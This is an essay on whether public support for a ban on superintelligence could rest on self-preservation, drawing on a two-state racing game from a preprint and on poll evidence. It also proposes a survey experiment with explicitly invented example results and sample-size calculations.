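The most hopeful reply to the pessimist is that a norm resting on self-preservation does not require a deep moral conviction. People avoid drinking bleach without believing it is shameful. The weapons experiments measure whether people will give up a benefit to keep a moral rule. On this view, superintelligence offers no benefit to give up, because whoever built it first would only be the first to lose control.

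A norm of this kind would not be a taboo in the strict sense, because people would drop it if they were convinced that someone had solved the control problem. But the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* is conditional too. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that a majority in the accompanying poll called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop superhuman AI. That reason is about consequences, and it may be enough to sustain the norm.

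Elites could also hold such a norm when the public does not, just as officers and strategists were more reluctant than citizens to use nuclear weapons. Browne says he recognizes the danger because he was responsible for nuclear weapons for years. The former American national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice also signed the statement.

### When self-interest favors a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the hopeful reply as a game between two states. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement. Each state either pauses or races. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and the catastrophe is worth −*C*.

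Suppose that the two states are evenly matched, that the loser gets nothing, and that both are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. Under the preprint's formulas, racing against a rival that has paused then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Its options are worth:

- pausing: 0.50
- racing: 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

The two are equal when *C* is about 1.6. A state will therefore pause if its rival does and if it considers losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

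If the rival is racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and the rival may lose control anyway:

- pausing: 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C*
- racing: 0.50 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*

Now *C* has to be about 9 before pausing is the better choice. A state whose *C* is between 1.6 and 9 will pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call this a trust game, because both states prefer a mutual pause but each fears pausing alone.

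The preprint is about governments, but a citizen deciding whether to support a ban could reason the same way. If she did, news that China was racing to build superintelligence would change her mind, even though she feared losing control of it and didn't want to dominate anyone. American restraint would do little to protect Americans from an uncontrollable system built in China, so self-preservation is a much stronger reason to support a ban that binds both countries than one that binds only the United States.

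Some people even see the danger of superintelligence as a reason to race to build it. Rendall and colleagues discuss a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build up a lead so that it could give up some of that lead to work on safety. They object that he assumed China would not attack first to prevent this, and that a government with a lead would care about safety, which the Trump administration has shown little sign of doing. These are good objections, but the plan may still appeal to a frightened public. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use.

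It is uncertain how many people would expect a rival to keep its side of a ban. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report on their 2018 survey, offers one dated piece of evidence. On average, Americans put the chance that the United States and China could cooperate on making AI's goals match human values at 48%, the highest average for the five problems in the survey.

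### People who doubt the danger

A realist would answer the hopeful reply by pointing out that self-preservation restrains only people who believe they are in danger. Anyone who doubts the danger will see an advantage in winning and no downside.

Suppose a citizen thinks the risk of losing control is 1% instead of 15%, and everything else in the game stays the same. If the rival has paused, pausing too makes sense to her only if she considers the catastrophe at least about 38 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival is racing, the ratio rises to about 170. People who imagine a serious but limited accident won't accept either ratio, though those who take the word "extinction" literally may still accept the first.

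Doubts about the danger of superintelligence are common. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* accuses "doomers" of seriously misrepresenting the risks and recommends standards like those governments have applied to railroads and aviation. According to Transformer, the director of the White House science office had dismissed AI's "existential risk" shortly before the statement appeared, and the White House's AI czar had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to treat superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence. After Hiroshima, people agreed on what an atomic bomb could do, but several of the works that Hatz reviews note that there is no comparable agreement about AI.

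The stories in the weapons experiments tell respondents what the facts are, which is a serious weakness in the analogy. In a real debate about superintelligence, people could choose which experts to believe, and those who want to beat China might find the reassuring ones more persuasive. Sagan suspected something similar of respondents who supported a strike and blamed its Iranian victims.

The advantage is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead. They also doubt that China is racing, and quote a researcher's conclusion that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted almost the entire story of such a race. Someone who doubted both the danger and the advantage would have little reason to support or oppose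 a ban. But the advantage is probably easier to believe in than the danger, because people know what it means for a rival to get ahead and have never seen humanity lose control of a machine, so the dispute over the facts strengthens the pessimistic case on balance.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters, new government safety institutes and two polls, in which 43% of respondents were concerned about AI causing human extinction and 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. But both polls date from spring 2023 and used different questions, so they can't show a trend. The game also gives both states the same cost of catastrophe. Its authors leave to later work the case the realist has in mind, in which states hold different beliefs about that cost.

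Elites may also fail to uphold the norm, even when some of them fear the technology. Browne wrote as he was retiring from the House of Lords, and Mullen and Rice had already left office. The officials with power over American policy at the time dismissed the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies have kept building more capable systems. They may have reasoned like a state in the trust game, which races because it expects the others to. If so, even people who sincerely fear the technology will build it when they believe a rival is about to.

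### An experiment with two moving parts

A direct test of the argument would need to vary both the rival's progress and the danger. The 2018 messages that GovAI describes varied the argument people read about the race, but not how far China had got or how likely anyone was to lose control.

In the simplest design, respondents are randomly assigned to four groups. Everyone reads that American companies could build superintelligence within about a year and that Congress is considering a ban, which China has not agreed to join. Half the respondents read that China has stopped its own work, and the other half read that China is also about a year from success. Within each half, half read that a scientific panel puts the chance of permanently losing control of the system, whoever builds it, at 1%, and the rest read 20%.

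*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) includes two questions that the experiment could adapt to measure its outcome. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, their support for banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans and for a global ban on data centers large enough to train it. Both questions need rewording to describe the American ban in the story. Answers above the midpoint would count as support. The experiment should leave out the paper's third question about bans because it concerns sentient machines, which raise separate moral issues.

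The table gives invented results that would fit different accounts of why people support a ban.

| Why people support the ban | 1% risk, China stopped | 1% risk, China close | 20% risk, China stopped | 20% risk, China close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They hold a taboo | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They dislike the technology but care more about the race | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| They fear losing control and think the ban protects them | 60% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
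| They fear losing control but expect China to cause it anyway | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The pessimist expects support to fall when China is close to superintelligence, even at the higher risk. If support didn't fall when the risk was 20%, self-preservation would be keeping it up, as the hopeful reply claims. If support fell even more at that risk, people would be reasoning like the state in the trust game, and campaigners would do better to ask for a ban that also binds China.

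The number of people needed depends on the size of the drop the researcher wants to detect. The usual target is 80% power, which means that if the drop is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the number per group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Four groups of 385 make 1,540 people, fewer than in the Korean experiment on nuclear and chemical strikes. Detecting a fall of 5 points would require about 1,530 people in each group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed.

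Finding out whether the danger changes the effect of the rival takes more people, since the researcher has to compare two drops, each with its own sampling error. To distinguish a fall of 10 points at the lower risk from no fall at the higher one, as in the third row of the table, the formula adds up the variation in all four groups:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 714

That is about 2,860 people in total. The Korean experiment excluded 9% of its respondents for failing attention checks, so with a similar failure rate a researcher would need to recruit at least 3,140.

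Two more groups could test the realist's claim about doubt. Both would read that half the panel puts the risk at 1% and the other half at 20%. If people average the two estimates, their support should fall between that of the 1% and 20% groups, whether or not China is close. But if their support falls in between when China has stopped and drops to the level of the 1% group when China is close, they are using the experts' disagreement as a reason to believe what suits them.

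The researcher should also ask everyone at the end how likely they personally think a loss of control is, because some respondents will not believe the panel. Those respondents should stay in the analysis. People who accept a 20% risk probably differ in other ways from people who don't, so dropping the ones who don't would make the groups no longer comparable. The answers would still show how far a scientific panel can move opinion about a danger nobody has seen.
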